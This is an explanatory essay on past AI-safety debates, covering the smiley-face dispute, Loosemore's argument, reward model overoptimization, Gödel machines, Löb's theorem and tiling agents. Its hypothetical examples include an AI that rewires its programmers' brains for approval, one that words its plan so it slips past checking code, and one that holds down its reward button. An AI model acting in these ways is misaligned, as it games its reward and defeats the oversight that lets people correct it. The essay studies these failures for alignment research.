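The judge could stop the AI but not steer it, because programmers who kept rejecting outcomes until they saw one they liked would be choosing humanity's future themselves. Yudkowsky thought that they should have perhaps three tries, which he equated with 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3), and he warned against flipping through sixteen solutions. Limiting the number of tries also reduces the chance of approving a bad design by mistake. Suppose every design is bad, and the judge has a 30% chance of wrongly approving each one, independently of the others. The chance that the judge approves one is about 66% within three tries (1 − 0.7³) and over 99% within sixteen.

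An outside judge would almost certainly notice human extinction. But Yudkowsky thought that even a very good future would contain something horrifying to people today, just as many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by the interracial marriages of 2000. The judge's horror would therefore be weak evidence that the AI had made a mistake.

Yudkowsky gave a case in which he didn't know the answer. Suppose the AI gave every individual whatever that individual's extrapolated wishes implied. A baby's wishes might not include growing into a human adult, so the AI might turn babies into strange, nonhuman minds. The judge would see grieving parents and read sophisticated moral arguments for letting this happen. Yudkowsky thought letting it happen would be wrong, but he wrote that if he set himself ten such questions, he would not get all ten right.

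The tolerant judge he wants might also approve more bad outcomes. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the outcomes a judge might see are good. A strict judge who approves 50% of the good outcomes and 5% of the bad ones ends up with about 9% bad outcomes among those she approves. For a tolerant judge who approves 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, that share is 25%. The programmers can try again after a wrong rejection, but a wrong approval may be irreversible. Unless delay is also very dangerous, that seems a reason to prefer the strict judge.

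Even a perfect moral judge would depend on the AI for her evidence, because the AI would have produced the prediction she was judging. If it had left something out or predicted badly, she would be judging a future that wasn't going to happen. She would be much like someone who inspects clean source code and then compiles it with Thompson's corrupted compiler. Her values would be an outside check on whether the predicted future was acceptable, but she would need evidence from another source to check whether the prediction was accurate.

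Yudkowsky had a rule of trusting nothing until you have seen that it works better than you do. He applied it to verification too, and wanted the AI to be significantly better than its programmers at checking whether a Friendly AI works sensibly. The programmers could test that on old mistakes, where they already knew the right answers. It is less clear how they could check the AI's answers to questions that were too hard for them.

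### The smiley-face dispute

Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued again in 2006, this time about whether a superintelligence could have a stupid goal. In a 2001 article, Hibbard had suggested building simple machines that would learn to recognise human happiness. Designers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative when they weren't. In June 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that used this proposal as an example of technical failure. He asked whether such a machine, once powerful enough, would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces.

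Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, called the scenario inconsistent because it required a system intelligent enough to rule the world but unable to tell a smiley face from a human being.

Yudkowsky (2006), in a message of 6 June, had replied that Hibbard was imagining an AI that receives its code, looks it over and hands it back if the code would do the wrong thing. "The AI *is* the code," he wrote. He used a well-known story about a US Army neural network trained to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network instead learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the weather had differed between the photographs with tanks and those without. Yudkowsky argued that a network the size of a galaxy could have learned the same wrong thing from the same photographs. The story may be a legend, since nobody seems to have traced the original experiment.

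Six days later he distinguished between telling two things apart and classifying them. Any AI could tell a smiley face from a smiling person, but it could still put both in the category it is trying to produce more of. He imagined an AI trained on 15 examples, with three smiles labeled positive and twelve other things, such as dogs, cats and boats, labeled negative. The AI later meets 18 new items, including two human smiles and three smiley faces. The training examples fit a rule that accepts only the human smiles, but they also fit one that accepts the smiley faces too. In fact, they don't rule out any of the eight ways to classify the three smiley faces.

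Hibbard answered that people rely on shared classifications all the time, and that they agree almost unanimously that a molecular smiley face isn't human. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as people do if it was rewarded for agreeing with them. In 2004 he had already replaced the hard-wired recogniser with two learning processes. One would keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, and would be rewarded when people agreed with it. The other would learn how to behave, and would be rewarded according to the happiness that the first process reported.

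Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem. A machine designed to seek human agreement must classify what counts as agreement, and it might count tiny molecular speakers playing "Yes! Good job!" He accepted that his objection sounded silly, but said that preventing such a silly result was a hard technical problem that extra intelligence wouldn't solve.

In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a system learns to act in ways that gain more reward, with one simple kind of neural network. He also asked Yudkowsky to show that every such system must fail. The complaint about neural networks doesn't apply to the 15 examples, which don't depend on any particular algorithm. But those examples show only that a system could learn the wrong rule, not that it would. Hibbard, however, offered no algorithm that would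 learn the right one, though the burden of proof he had proposed for designers in 2003 required him to provide it.

He doubted that anyone could prove an AI would stay friendly for ever, and thought "more likely" was about the best anyone could achieve. Yudkowsky wanted proof, which his institute later pursued through mathematical logic. He had already abandoned his own earlier design, described in *Creating Friendly AI*. When Hibbard remarked that he had surely not repudiated everything in it, Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal there that he would still call correct, except perhaps one piece of standard probability theory.

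Six years later, Hibbard (2012) withdrew his own proposal in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, though for a different reason. He wrote that an AI rewarded for satisfying people would modify them to make them easier to satisfy. He still thought the smiley-face argument was wrong but called it moot. The new problem could arise even if the AI recognized satisfaction correctly, because the modified people might really be satisfied, but in a way that few people would choose beforehand.

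Hibbard credited the AI researchers Marcus Hutter, in a 2005 book, and Daniel Dewey, in a 2011 paper, with describing the general problem. In 2003 he had hoped that an AI would notice that tolerant people are happier and promote tolerance. This too would make people happier by changing them, but he liked the change, so he didn't see it as a warning. The reviewing AIs in his 2003 plan would have had the same incentive, so they would have had no obvious reason to report it as a fault.

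### Loosemore's argument from fallibility

Richard Loosemore, of Wells College in New York State, thought Hibbard had been right in 2006 to call the scenario inconsistent. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, took as his main example an AI whose programmers tell it to make people happy. It decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure, and the programmers protest. He argued that no superintelligent machine would go ahead. His argument runs roughly as follows:

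1. The machine knows that its reasoning is fallible. Its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, new information can overturn its beliefs, its probabilities contain errors, and it sometimes has to cut a search short, so that its conclusion depends on where it stopped.
2. The programmers tell it that the drip conflicts with their intentions and is the result of a design error.
3. The machine knows that design errors are among the things that can lead its reasoning astray.
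4. A coherent machine would therefore reconsider the plan.

The machines in these scenarios don't reconsider, so Loosemore inferred that the scenarios relied on a further rule, which he named the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. A machine with this rule cannot consider that its own reasoning may have gone wrong, even when it has evidence that a conclusion is unsound. It would have to know that it was fallible and act as if it weren't. Loosemore thought a superintelligence would redesign itself to remove this contradiction.

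He blamed the scenarios on a type of architecture that he called Canonical Logical AI. Such a system represents both the world and its goals in explicit statements made of symbols with clear meanings, and it chooses whatever action has the highest expected score. A misreading of one goal statement can therefore affect everything it does. His alternative, Swarm Relaxation Intelligence, consists of many small elements that keep adjusting to one another to satisfy a large number of weak constraints, and no single element has to represent anything in particular. The system's motives would also be spread across the elements, so the whole context would influence each decision.

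He wrote that nobody had built a human-level Canonical Logical AI, while about seven billion swarm relaxation intelligences already existed, namely people. That is a fair reason to be wary of confident claims about all future machines. But people are doubtful evidence that his preferred design would be safe. They often do things they know to be wrong, and they don't generally adopt the "purpose" of the process that shaped them. Natural selection gave people sexual desire because it led to children, and many people who understand this still use contraception.

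Loosemore also suggested a practical safeguard, "checking code" that would compare the machine's motives with the programmers' stated intentions. According to Loosemore, Yudkowsky called this an extremely good idea in a 2011 paper but warned that an AI that had to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might find it more effective to rewire their brains than to change the code.

Loosemore asked why a machine that has to check with its programmers before acting would rewire their brains before checking. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version that he posted on the forum LessWrong, Loosemore (2015) accused Yudkowsky of assuming without saying so that efficiency overrides every other instruction, when a designer could simply give it a lower priority.

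Yudkowsky and Loosemore were describing different safeguards. If the AI's goal is to maximise approval, brain surgery is a way to get more of it. If every action requires approval, so does the surgery, and Loosemore's objection succeeds. But the requirement has to cover every action that could influence the answer, including how the AI describes its plan. An AI that asked permission "to improve public health" and then installed the drips would have passed a badly written check. The programmers would also have to make sure the checking code survived when the AI rewrote itself. Loosemore expected it to survive because a coherent machine would choose to keep it, so the safeguard depends on his main argument.

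### Doubting a belief and doubting a goal

Rob Bensinger had answered an earlier form of that argument in a 2013 essay on LessWrong, *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care*. He argued that a superintelligence might understand exactly what its makers had meant, but that this understanding would affect its actions only if it already had a goal that made their meaning matter. The makers could not leave the AI to supply that goal itself, because they would have to put the goal in while the system was still too simple to work out what they meant. By the time it could work that out, it would already be acting on whatever goal they had given it.

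*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a LessWrong discussion of Loosemore's essay, contains the most precise version of this reply. One commenter suggested that Loosemore's opponents assumed "value infallibility or goal infallibility" rather than logical infallibility. The AI could be humble about all its beliefs, and could even accept that the programmers hated its plan and regarded its goal as a mistake. But if the goal was to bring human brain chemistry as close as possible to a recorded pattern, nothing they said about true happiness would count against the dopamine drip.

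The difference is easy to see in the standard formula for a system that maximises expected utility. It chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

Σ *P*(*w* | *a*, *e*) *U*(*w*)

where *w* runs over the possible outcomes, *e* is the evidence so far, and *U* is the score that the goal gives each outcome. The programmers' protest is part of *e*, so it can change the probabilities. It can't change *U*. A machine could revise every probability correctly and still install the drips.

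This leaves a gap between the third and fourth steps of Loosemore's argument. The design is mistaken by the programmers' standards, so the machine should believe that they made a mistake. It doesn't follow that the machine should act differently, unless its goal gives weight to what they intended. If a programmer wants a chess program to play entertaining games but programs it only to win, the program isn't contradicting itself when it plays dull, winning chess.

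Loosemore replied that his opponents had missed his definition. He used "the Doctrine" to name the behaviour they described, in which a machine sticks to the literal wording of its goal despite overwhelming evidence that its plan doesn't fit the goal's purpose. He also reported that Stephen Omohundro, one of the researchers he was criticising, had readily agreed that the Doctrine was implicit in the kinds of AI they discussed. A commenter pointed out that there were now two versions of it. In one, the machine does something stupid because it thinks it is correct. In the other, it realises the act is stupid but is compelled to do it anyway. Loosemore said he had meant something close to the second version. But such a machine knows it is fallible and doesn't deny it, so the contradiction that was supposed to force it to redesign itself is gone.

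He also argued, without relying on a contradiction, that a machine that ignores massive evidence about the drip has probably been ignoring evidence all along, and so could never have learned enough to become dangerous. This objection is strong against a machine that misjudges facts but weaker against one with a badly chosen goal, because that machine has every reason to be accurate about whatever helps to achieve the goal. Still, a bad goal might well cause odd behaviour early on, when the programmers could correct it. Yudkowsky's scenario requires the AI to behave well throughout development and go wrong only once it has new powers. Neither man had evidence about how often that would happen.

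Some commenters thought that Bensinger's side was also assuming too much. One argued that whether a system keeps its goals depends on how its designers built it, and that human goals plainly change. Another replied that programs always execute their code, so whatever process changes an AI's goals is the real, fixed goal. That definition of "goal" is too broad. A paperclip-making program that crashes has also executed its code, but nobody would say that crashing was its goal. The reply from Bensinger's side therefore shows that a machine could understand its makers and ignore them, but not that most machines would.

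Programmers can make a goal open to correction by having the machine treat it as uncertain. Suppose the AI gives a 95% probability to the goal "maximise pleasure" and 5% to "do what people would endorse". The drip scores +100 under the first goal and −1,000 under the second, while doing nothing scores 0 under both. The expected score of the drip is 95 − 50 = +45, so the AI goes ahead. If the programmers' protest lowers the probability of "maximise pleasure" to 50%, the expected score becomes 50 − 500 = −450, and the AI stops. Any probability below about 91% would stop it.

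Such a machine would behave much as Loosemore expected, and Yudkowsky's 2001 design had a similar feature, since it treated programmers' statements as evidence about the goal. But somebody has to write the rule for what counts as evidence and how much it counts. One example in the forum discussion is an AI whose goal is to do whatever its programmers say will make humans happy. They could convince it that it had misunderstood them, but nobody could convince it that it should listen to the rest of humanity as well. Hibbard had raised this problem in 2003 when he asked what "mistaken" meant. An AI needs some standard to look for errors in its goal, and neither side explained how to find an error in that standard.

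When a commenter asked Loosemore what final goal he would choose, he suggested a long, vague and generous statement that included language against going to extremes. The commenter thought this came close to telling the machine to "do it right". Loosemore preferred to give an AI no final goal and to rely on a mass of contextual constraints, but he had no working system to show how these would keep its behaviour acceptable.

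### What language models changed

These arguments were about imaginary machines. Current language models can explain in detail why a dopamine drip isn't what people mean by happiness, and their developers did not program that understanding by hand. They also look more like Loosemore's swarm than his logical machine, since their knowledge is spread across billions of numbers, most of which have no clear meaning on their own.

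In *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that this should count against MIRI's earlier pessimism. He said that MIRI's researchers had thought it very hard to specify human values in a form that a machine could use, and that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could already judge outcomes about as well as most people. He didn't claim that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. Yudkowsky replied that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into the AI's predictions, and that MIRI had always been talking about preferences.

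Yudkowsky seems to be right about the distinction. A model that condemns the drip when someone asks about it has shown that it can predict or share a human judgement, but not what it would do in pursuit of some other goal. Hibbard's position, however, is stronger than it was in 2006, at least on classification. Modern systems do learn to sort familiar cases largely as people do, and few would confuse a smiley face with a happy person. Machines also came to understand a good deal about human intentions before they were too powerful to stop, which is a better order of events than Bensinger feared. Designers can therefore use that understanding when they set a goal or write checking code.

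Developers already do something like what Hibbard proposed in 2004. They train one model to predict which answers people will prefer, and then train a chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton tested how far such a score can be trusted. They used a large model as a stand-in for human judges, trained smaller models to predict which answers it would score higher, and then searched for answers that the smaller models scored highly. At first the large model's scores for these answers rose too. With further optimisation they fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

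The imitators had learned the stand-in's preferences well enough for ordinary answers. Optimisation then found unusual answers that they misjudged, much as Yudkowsky's smiley faces fell outside his 15 training examples. A language model used as checking code could have the same problem if the AI it is checking searches for plans the model will approve.

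## What a reasoner can prove about its own reasoning

In 2006, Yudkowsky told Hibbard that a friendly AI needed proof, an approach he had dismissed five years earlier. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he repeated a "Law of Pragmatism" from another of his 2001 documents, according to which any form of thinking with a mathematical formalisation or a provably correct implementation is "too simple to contribute materially to intelligence". He also thought that no simple formula could prevent mistakes, because preventing them is as hard as intelligence itself. The AI would have to catch its own errors with layers of checks. Local rules that take little computation would suggest a plan, and the AI would compare the whole plan with its goals before acting.

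By 2004, Yudkowsky wanted a guarantee that an AI would keep its target as it modified itself. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, his first requirement for Friendly AI was to solve the problem of keeping an "abstract invariant" in a system that rewrites its own goals. An invariant is a property that survives every change, and here it is the target the AI aims at. He thought this problem was relatively straightforward in theory. He listed probabilistic self-modification with no fixed target among the ways to wipe out humanity, and contrasted it with deductive self-improvement, which would preserve the target with a probability of about 100%. In a 2008 post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he asked for techniques strong enough to survive a billion self-modifications in a row, and said that testing could not guarantee that an AI had the right values.

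The change was large, but the guarantee he wanted in 2008 covered only the AI's internal criterion for choosing actions. The rest of its thinking could stay messy as long as it couldn't alter that criterion. He still did not believe that programmers could prove a whole mind correct.

### Why small errors add up

An AI that rewrites itself many times needs more than good odds that each rewrite is safe, because small risks accumulate. Suppose that it rewrites itself 1,000 times, and that each rewrite has an independent 0.1% chance of changing its goals harmfully. The chance of no harmful change is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 10,000 rewrites, it is about 1 in 22,000. For a 99% chance of getting through a billion rewrites without a harmful change, the risk at each would have to be about one in a hundred billion.

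Michael Wilson, an AI developer, argued on a mailing list that any serious uncertainty that compounds from one rewrite to the next would soon make a theory of AI safety useless. He preferred a provable theory, with many layers of redundancy in case it was wrong. His fallback was to use proofs to narrow the range of possible behaviour and a probability calculation, perhaps with experiments, to cover what remained.

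The 37% figure depends heavily on its assumptions. If the AI notices and reverses nine out of ten harmful changes before the next rewrite, its chance of getting through all 1,000 rewrites rises to about 90%. If the risk halves with every rewrite because the AI is becoming more competent, the total risk never exceeds 0.2%, however many rewrites there are.

Yudkowsky said in a conversation in October 2013 (edited transcript, MIRI 2014) that an AI could recover in this way from mistaken beliefs but not from mistaken goals. If an AI came to believe that things fall upwards, its predictions would fail, and its healthy parts could notice the faulty one. But "reality doesn't bite back" when goals are mistaken, he said, so if a rewrite altered a tenth of the AI's goals, nothing in its experience would show that the new tenth was wrong.

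The risk also depends on whether errors are independent. If each of 1,000 rewrites carries an independent 0.1% chance of harm, the chance of no harm is 37%. If the only risk is a 0.1% chance of a fault in one checking procedure used for all of them, the chance of no harm is 99.9%. Correlated errors make a panel of checkers much less useful, because the panel needs only one member to catch each mistake. But a series of rewrites is safe only if every rewrite is safe, so it is better for them to share a single risk than for each to add its own. Yudkowsky said in 2013 that he hoped for self-modification without "a conditionally independent probability of error each time". A good proof system would make that possible if the system itself was correct.

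### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

A year before Yudkowsky's 2004 paper, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber described a machine that changes itself only after finding a proof (*Gödel Machines*, 2003). The machine starts with a program that has two parts, an ordinary problem solver and a searcher for proofs. The program also contains axioms that describe the computer's hardware, the program itself, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, which is a formula that scores how well the machine is doing. A typical utility function is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its lifetime.

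The machine then works as follows:

1. The searcher runs many small programs, each of which can write out a proof and propose replacement code.
2. These programs can add a line to a proof only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what is currently in the machine's memory. They have no instruction for adding an unsupported line.
3. A checking instruction looks at the last line. It must say that switching to the replacement at a certain time gives higher utility than carrying on with the present program.
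4. If it does, and that time has not passed, the machine switches. The replacement may overwrite everything in the old program, including the searcher.

The comparison in step 3 is demanding because "carrying on" includes searching for other replacements. Suppose a replacement would raise the machine's score from 10 to 12, but a little more searching would find one that raises it to 20, even after allowing for the delay. Switching now would be worse than waiting, and a machine with true axioms could not prove otherwise. Schmidhuber therefore proves that every switch is "globally optimal", meaning that the machine scores higher by switching than by waiting for an alternative. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't lead to a contradiction.

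A Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove to be one. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this, because he thinks people couldn't do much with such an improvement either. This seems hasty, since programmers routinely adopt new code because it ran well in tests. The machine could imitate them to some extent, because it can record its observations as lines in a proof and its axioms include probability theory. But it would still need axioms relating past trials to future ones.

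Finding the proofs could also take a very long time. The initial searcher gives each small program a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If the programming language has ten instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets a share of 1 in 10²⁰. Schmidhuber shows that the search takes at most a constant multiple of the time that the fastest suitable program would need alone. Here that constant is about 10²⁰, so a proof that the right program could write in a microsecond might take some three million years to appear. The machine may later replace its searcher with a faster one, but it has to use the slow one to find the first replacement. Schmidhuber would reply that some useful proofs are easy. His example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of one of the searcher's own subroutines, for which the machine needs to prove only that the change saves more time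 than it takes.

### What Gödel and Löb proved

The machine assumes its axioms without proof, and it cannot even prove that they are consistent. The logician Kurt Gödel showed this in 1931 with his second incompleteness theorem, which applies to any formal system *T* that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and whose proofs a computer could check. If *T* is consistent, *T* cannot prove its own consistency.

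An inconsistent system, by contrast, proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent. Reid complained that an honest man and a liar will both vouch for their own honesty. Among formal systems of this kind, though, only inconsistent ones prove their own consistency, so a proof in *T* of *T*'s own consistency would show that *T* is inconsistent.

Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955, now called Löb's theorem. If *T* proves □*P* → *P*, where □*P* means "*P* is provable in *T*", then *T* proves *P*.

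The formula □*P* → *P* means that if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true. Anyone who trusts *T* would presumably accept this for every *P*. That amounts to accepting that *T* is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. But by Löb's theorem, *T* can prove □*P* → *P* only when it can also prove *P*.

The proof is short. Assume that *T* proves □*P* → *P*.

1. Gödel's method for making sentences refer to themselves gives a sentence *L* that *T* proves equivalent to □*L* → *P*. In words, *L* says "if this sentence is provable, then *P*".
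2. Suppose that *L* is provable. Then □*L* → *P* is provable, because it is equivalent to *L*. And □*L* is provable, because *T* can check its own proofs. Together they make *P* provable. All this reasoning can take place inside *T*, so *T* proves □*L* → □*P*.
3. By assumption, *T* proves □*P* → *P*. So *T* proves □*L* → *P*.
4. That formula is equivalent to *L*, so *T* proves *L*.
5. *T* can check this proof too, so it proves □*L*. From □*L* and the formula in step 3, it proves *P*.

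Gödel's theorem follows if *P* is the statement "0 = 1". *T* is consistent exactly when it doesn't prove 0 = 1, which is equivalent to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If *T* could prove that implication, it would also prove 0 = 1.

The argument uses little more than the ability to check one's own proofs and combine them, so it applies well beyond arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that the standard logics of knowledge and belief in philosophy, computer science and game theory make similar assumptions. If □*P* means "the agent knows *P*", the usual axiom that nobody can know a falsehood is □*P* → *P*, for every *P*. Once the logic allows self-referring sentences, Löb's theorem implies that the agent knows everything, including that 0 = 1. The same problem arises for belief if we assume only that the agent never believes a contradiction. The paper concludes that these logics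 can't describe agents that reason about their own reasoning, and offers two replacements that avoid the problem.

These results apply to idealised agents, which draw every conclusion their rules allow. A person or language model that says "I'm usually right" doesn't thereby come to believe that 0 = 1. Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove, but it doesn't determine how much evidence someone might have about their own reliability.

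A version of Löb's theorem applies even when proofs are limited in length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses this version and shows that a weaker assumption about the proof system is enough. The paper considers a program that cooperates with another program only if it finds a sufficiently short proof that the other will cooperate. When the program meets a copy of itself, each copy's decision depends on a proof about the other's. Despite this circularity, the theorem implies that both copies find the proof and cooperate if the length limit is high enough.

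Such self-fulfilling conclusions can also do damage. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) describes a policy that can establish that a certain claim would be correct if the policy accepted it. If the policy's reasoning satisfies the conditions of Löb's theorem, it will accept the claim. For example, a forecasting system that the public follows closely might consider the claim that customers will empty a certain bank tomorrow. The claim would come true if the system endorsed it, so the system endorses it and starts a bank run. Anyone who later scored the forecast would mark it correct. An attacker could look for claims like this.

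### Trusting a successor

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-improving AI in a 2013 paper for MIRI, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it is willing to build another agent much like itself, which is willing to build another, and so on. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* states the problem as how the original agent can trust its successors to keep goals similar to its own. The natural answer is for the original agent to prove that whatever its successors conclude will be true.

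A hypothetical controller in a chemical plant opens a valve only after proving, in *T*, that opening it is safe. Its designers offer it a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same *T*. Before handing over control, the controller tries to prove that every valve the successor opens will be safe to open.

The controller can work out from the successor's code that the successor will open valve 7 only after finding a proof in *T* that opening valve 7 is safe. It then has to get from "*T* proves that opening valve 7 is safe" to "opening valve 7 is safe", which is □*P* → *P* again. By Löb's theorem, the controller can take that step only if *T* already proves that opening valve 7 is safe, and the same goes for every other valve. So the controller can approve its successor in this way only if *T* proves every valve safe, in which case the plant hardly needs the rule. MIRI's researchers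 called this limitation the Löbian obstacle. It applies even though a successor using a sound *T* would never open a valve unsafely.

The controller will open valve 7 when it has the proof, but it can't approve a copy of itself that will act on a proof the controller hasn't seen. It has the same difficulty deciding whether to leave itself switched on overnight. It could try to work out and check each of the successor's decisions in advance, but if it could do that, it would have little use for a faster successor.

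Schmidhuber's machine can avoid the obstacle in easy cases. If a rewrite makes a subroutine run faster and changes nothing else, the machine will make the same later decisions whether it switches or not, so it doesn't have to establish whether those decisions are good. A new proof searcher whose later rewrites nobody can foresee is a harder case. Schmidhuber says that any proof that a rewrite is useful automatically covers all the later rewrites it leads to. That is true of any such proof the machine finds, but Löb's theorem restricts which of these proofs exist.

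### Partial escapes

One way around this limit is to use a stronger system to approve a weaker one. Let *T*₁ be *T* with an extra axiom saying that *T* is sound. Löb's theorem does not prevent a controller that reasons in *T*₁ from approving a successor that reasons in *T*. But the controller can't approve a successor that also reasons in *T*₁, because that would take *T*₂, which has an axiom saying that *T*₁ is sound. For a chain of 1,000 successors, each approved by its predecessor, the first controller would have to reason in *T*₁₀₀₀, and each successor would have a weaker logic than its maker. Someone would also have to accept the first controller's system without proof.

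Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to stop the logic from weakening at each step, but they considered the underlying problem only partly solved. Their main results were for agents in deterministic worlds, whereas every real AI has to deal with uncertainty. They called their extension to probabilities very crude, and left open how an agent that uses probabilities should decide whether to modify itself.

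Another way is to give up certainty. *Logical Induction*, published in 2016 by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, describes an algorithm for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The algorithm treats the probabilities as prices in an imaginary betting market and sets them so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A trader could exploit regular errors in the prices, so such errors disappear over time.

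One consequence is a kind of self-trust. Roughly, if the algorithm conditions on its later probability for a statement being above 90%, its present probability for that statement is at least 90%. It also becomes confident that its axioms will not produce a contradiction in proofs up to a given length, even as that length grows. Neither result conflicts with Gödel's theorem, because assigning a high probability to a statement is different from proving it.

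However, these results hold only in the limit. The theorem does not bound how far the algorithm is from trusting itself properly on any particular day, and it allows any finite number of bad judgements. That may be acceptable for a mathematician with unlimited time, but an AI that a single bad rewrite could ruin needs a guarantee at the time of the rewrite, which the theorem does not provide. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

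Some more recent work finds similar limits. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of unsigned working notes, considers an agent that misjudges its own future choices by some amount ε. The argument guarantees only that no self-modification will look more than ε better to the agent than leaving itself alone. Removing the incentive altogether would require the error to shrink to zero as the agent learned, uniformly across the situations in which it might modify itself. The notes are a weak source, but their condition resembles the one in *Logical Induction*. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that a self-improving system cannot fully certify its successor and requires only approximate trust over a limited period. When that period ends, someone or something has to decide whether to extend it.

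### A checker small enough to read

Engineers who need reliable proofs usually depend on a small, fixed core that people can examine, like that of the proof checker used to verify seL4, rather than on a system's proof of its own soundness. Lenat took a similar precaution with Eurisko.

HOL Light, a theorem prover by the British computer scientist John Harrison, has a core, or kernel, of about 400 lines. The rest of the program may search for proofs in any way, but only the kernel can create a theorem, by applying a few simple rules of inference. A bug in a search routine may waste time or miss a proof, but it can't produce a false theorem if the kernel is correct. The instructions for writing proofs in Schmidhuber's machine have the same purpose as the kernel.

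With a kernel like this, it doesn't matter who or what found the proof. Yudkowsky said in 2013 that he wouldn't care what produced the proofs for such a subsystem, unless it was a hostile superintelligence that could break out and destroy the rest of the system. A mathematician can accept a million-line proof from an AI she distrusts, as long as the kernel accepts it and she has read the statement of the theorem carefully. The length of the proof adds very little risk, because the kernel checks every line against the same few rules. People can also independently write a second kernel and check the proof with both.

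In *Towards Self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), Harrison used HOL Light to check a detailed model of its own kernel. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, HOL Light cannot prove its own soundness if it is consistent, so he proved two related results. In ordinary HOL Light, he proved that the logic is sound without its axiom of infinity, which says that an infinite collection exists. He then added an axiom that provides a much larger collection, and proved in this stronger system that the original logic, including the axiom of infinity, is sound. His model left out the rules for introducing definitions, which Ramana Kumar and colleagues covered later.

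A faulty kernel might accept a faulty proof of its own correctness, so this resembles Roxanne checking her fuel gauge against itself. But an accidental fault is unlikely to have that effect, because Harrison had to explain in detail why each rule preserves truth, and a mistake in a rule would most likely have left him unable to finish the proof for that rule. Someone who deliberately corrupted the kernel could make it approve itself, as Thompson's compiler did, and then only an outside check would help.

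### What a proof doesn't cover

Even a perfect kernel shows only that a theorem follows from its axioms. The resident could use one to confirm the calculation of how often accident counts drop by chance, but not to find out whether accidents on the main road happen at random. De Millo's objection about specifications and Fetzer's about hardware also apply here.

In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky agreed that proofs would not cover the outside world. He said that transistors have a structure that suits logic and that the environment doesn't. He wanted theorems about how the AI reasons, ideally showing that it updates its beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, but he conceded that such updating would take too much computing. He suggested proving instead that the AI approximates the right calculation without losing accuracy at each self-modification, but added that this probably wasn't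 possible either. He still thought it might be possible to prove that the AI could expect its reasoning to improve, without each rewrite adding a new chance of error. Such a proof would be useful, but it would fall far short of showing that the AI will behave well.

The goal is the most serious omission. Under one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, the machine's total reward goes up by 3 whenever two particular bits of its input are both 1. In a household robot, those bits might come from a button that the owner presses when she is pleased. The axiom refers to the bits but not to the owner. If the robot found a way to hold the button down, it might be able to produce a correct proof that this was the best thing it could do.

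Proof could even make such a mistake permanent. Yudkowsky's 2004 list of ways to wipe out humanity includes a system that preserves its target with near certainty, but whose programmers have misunderstood what the target means. In the 2008 post, he expects that by default, researchers with shallow insight will build an AI that improves itself haphazardly, and that its values will drift until it is clever enough to guarantee its own improvements, then never change again. A less rigorous system might drift into something its makers could correct, but it might equally drift away from a good goal.

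### The case for testing

One clear advantage of tests over proofs is that they run the real machine. A test may therefore expose a false axiom about the hardware or an omission in the specification, which a proof that relies on that axiom or specification can't do.

Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who met MIRI in 2013, wanted to rely more on tests. Steinhardt was then a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, compared the problem with sending a robot to Mars, where engineers prove some properties, test some parts and install spare hardware for the rest. Steinhardt replied that a Mars rover works in a very restricted environment because space is mostly empty. He thought the greater complexity of general AI was a reason to depend less on formal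 proof. According to MIRI's summary of the meeting, which a mailing-list member reposted, Steinhardt said that logical approaches are unlikely to scale up to human-level AI.

Steinhardt has been right so far about what people would build. The leading AI systems are trained neural networks, and nobody has a proof that any of them will behave well. But developers may have chosen such systems because they work, regardless of whether testing can make them safe.

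Yudkowsky said he trusted statistical guarantees to hold under their stated assumptions. If 1,000 items drawn from a well-mixed barrel are all good, the next is very likely to be good too. But that guarantee doesn't cover a real-world trial that follows 10,000 simulated ones, because the real trial isn't drawn from the same barrel. He expected many things to change at once when an AI became far more capable than people, including some that nobody had been able to vary beforehand. Steinhardt answered that the world changes all the time, so a system that couldn't cope with change would fail long before it became powerful. Amodei also thought that safety and competence might go together, because many dangerous AIs would first make mistakes about the world that disabled them. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI has to work to be safe, but he thought an unsafe AI could still work.

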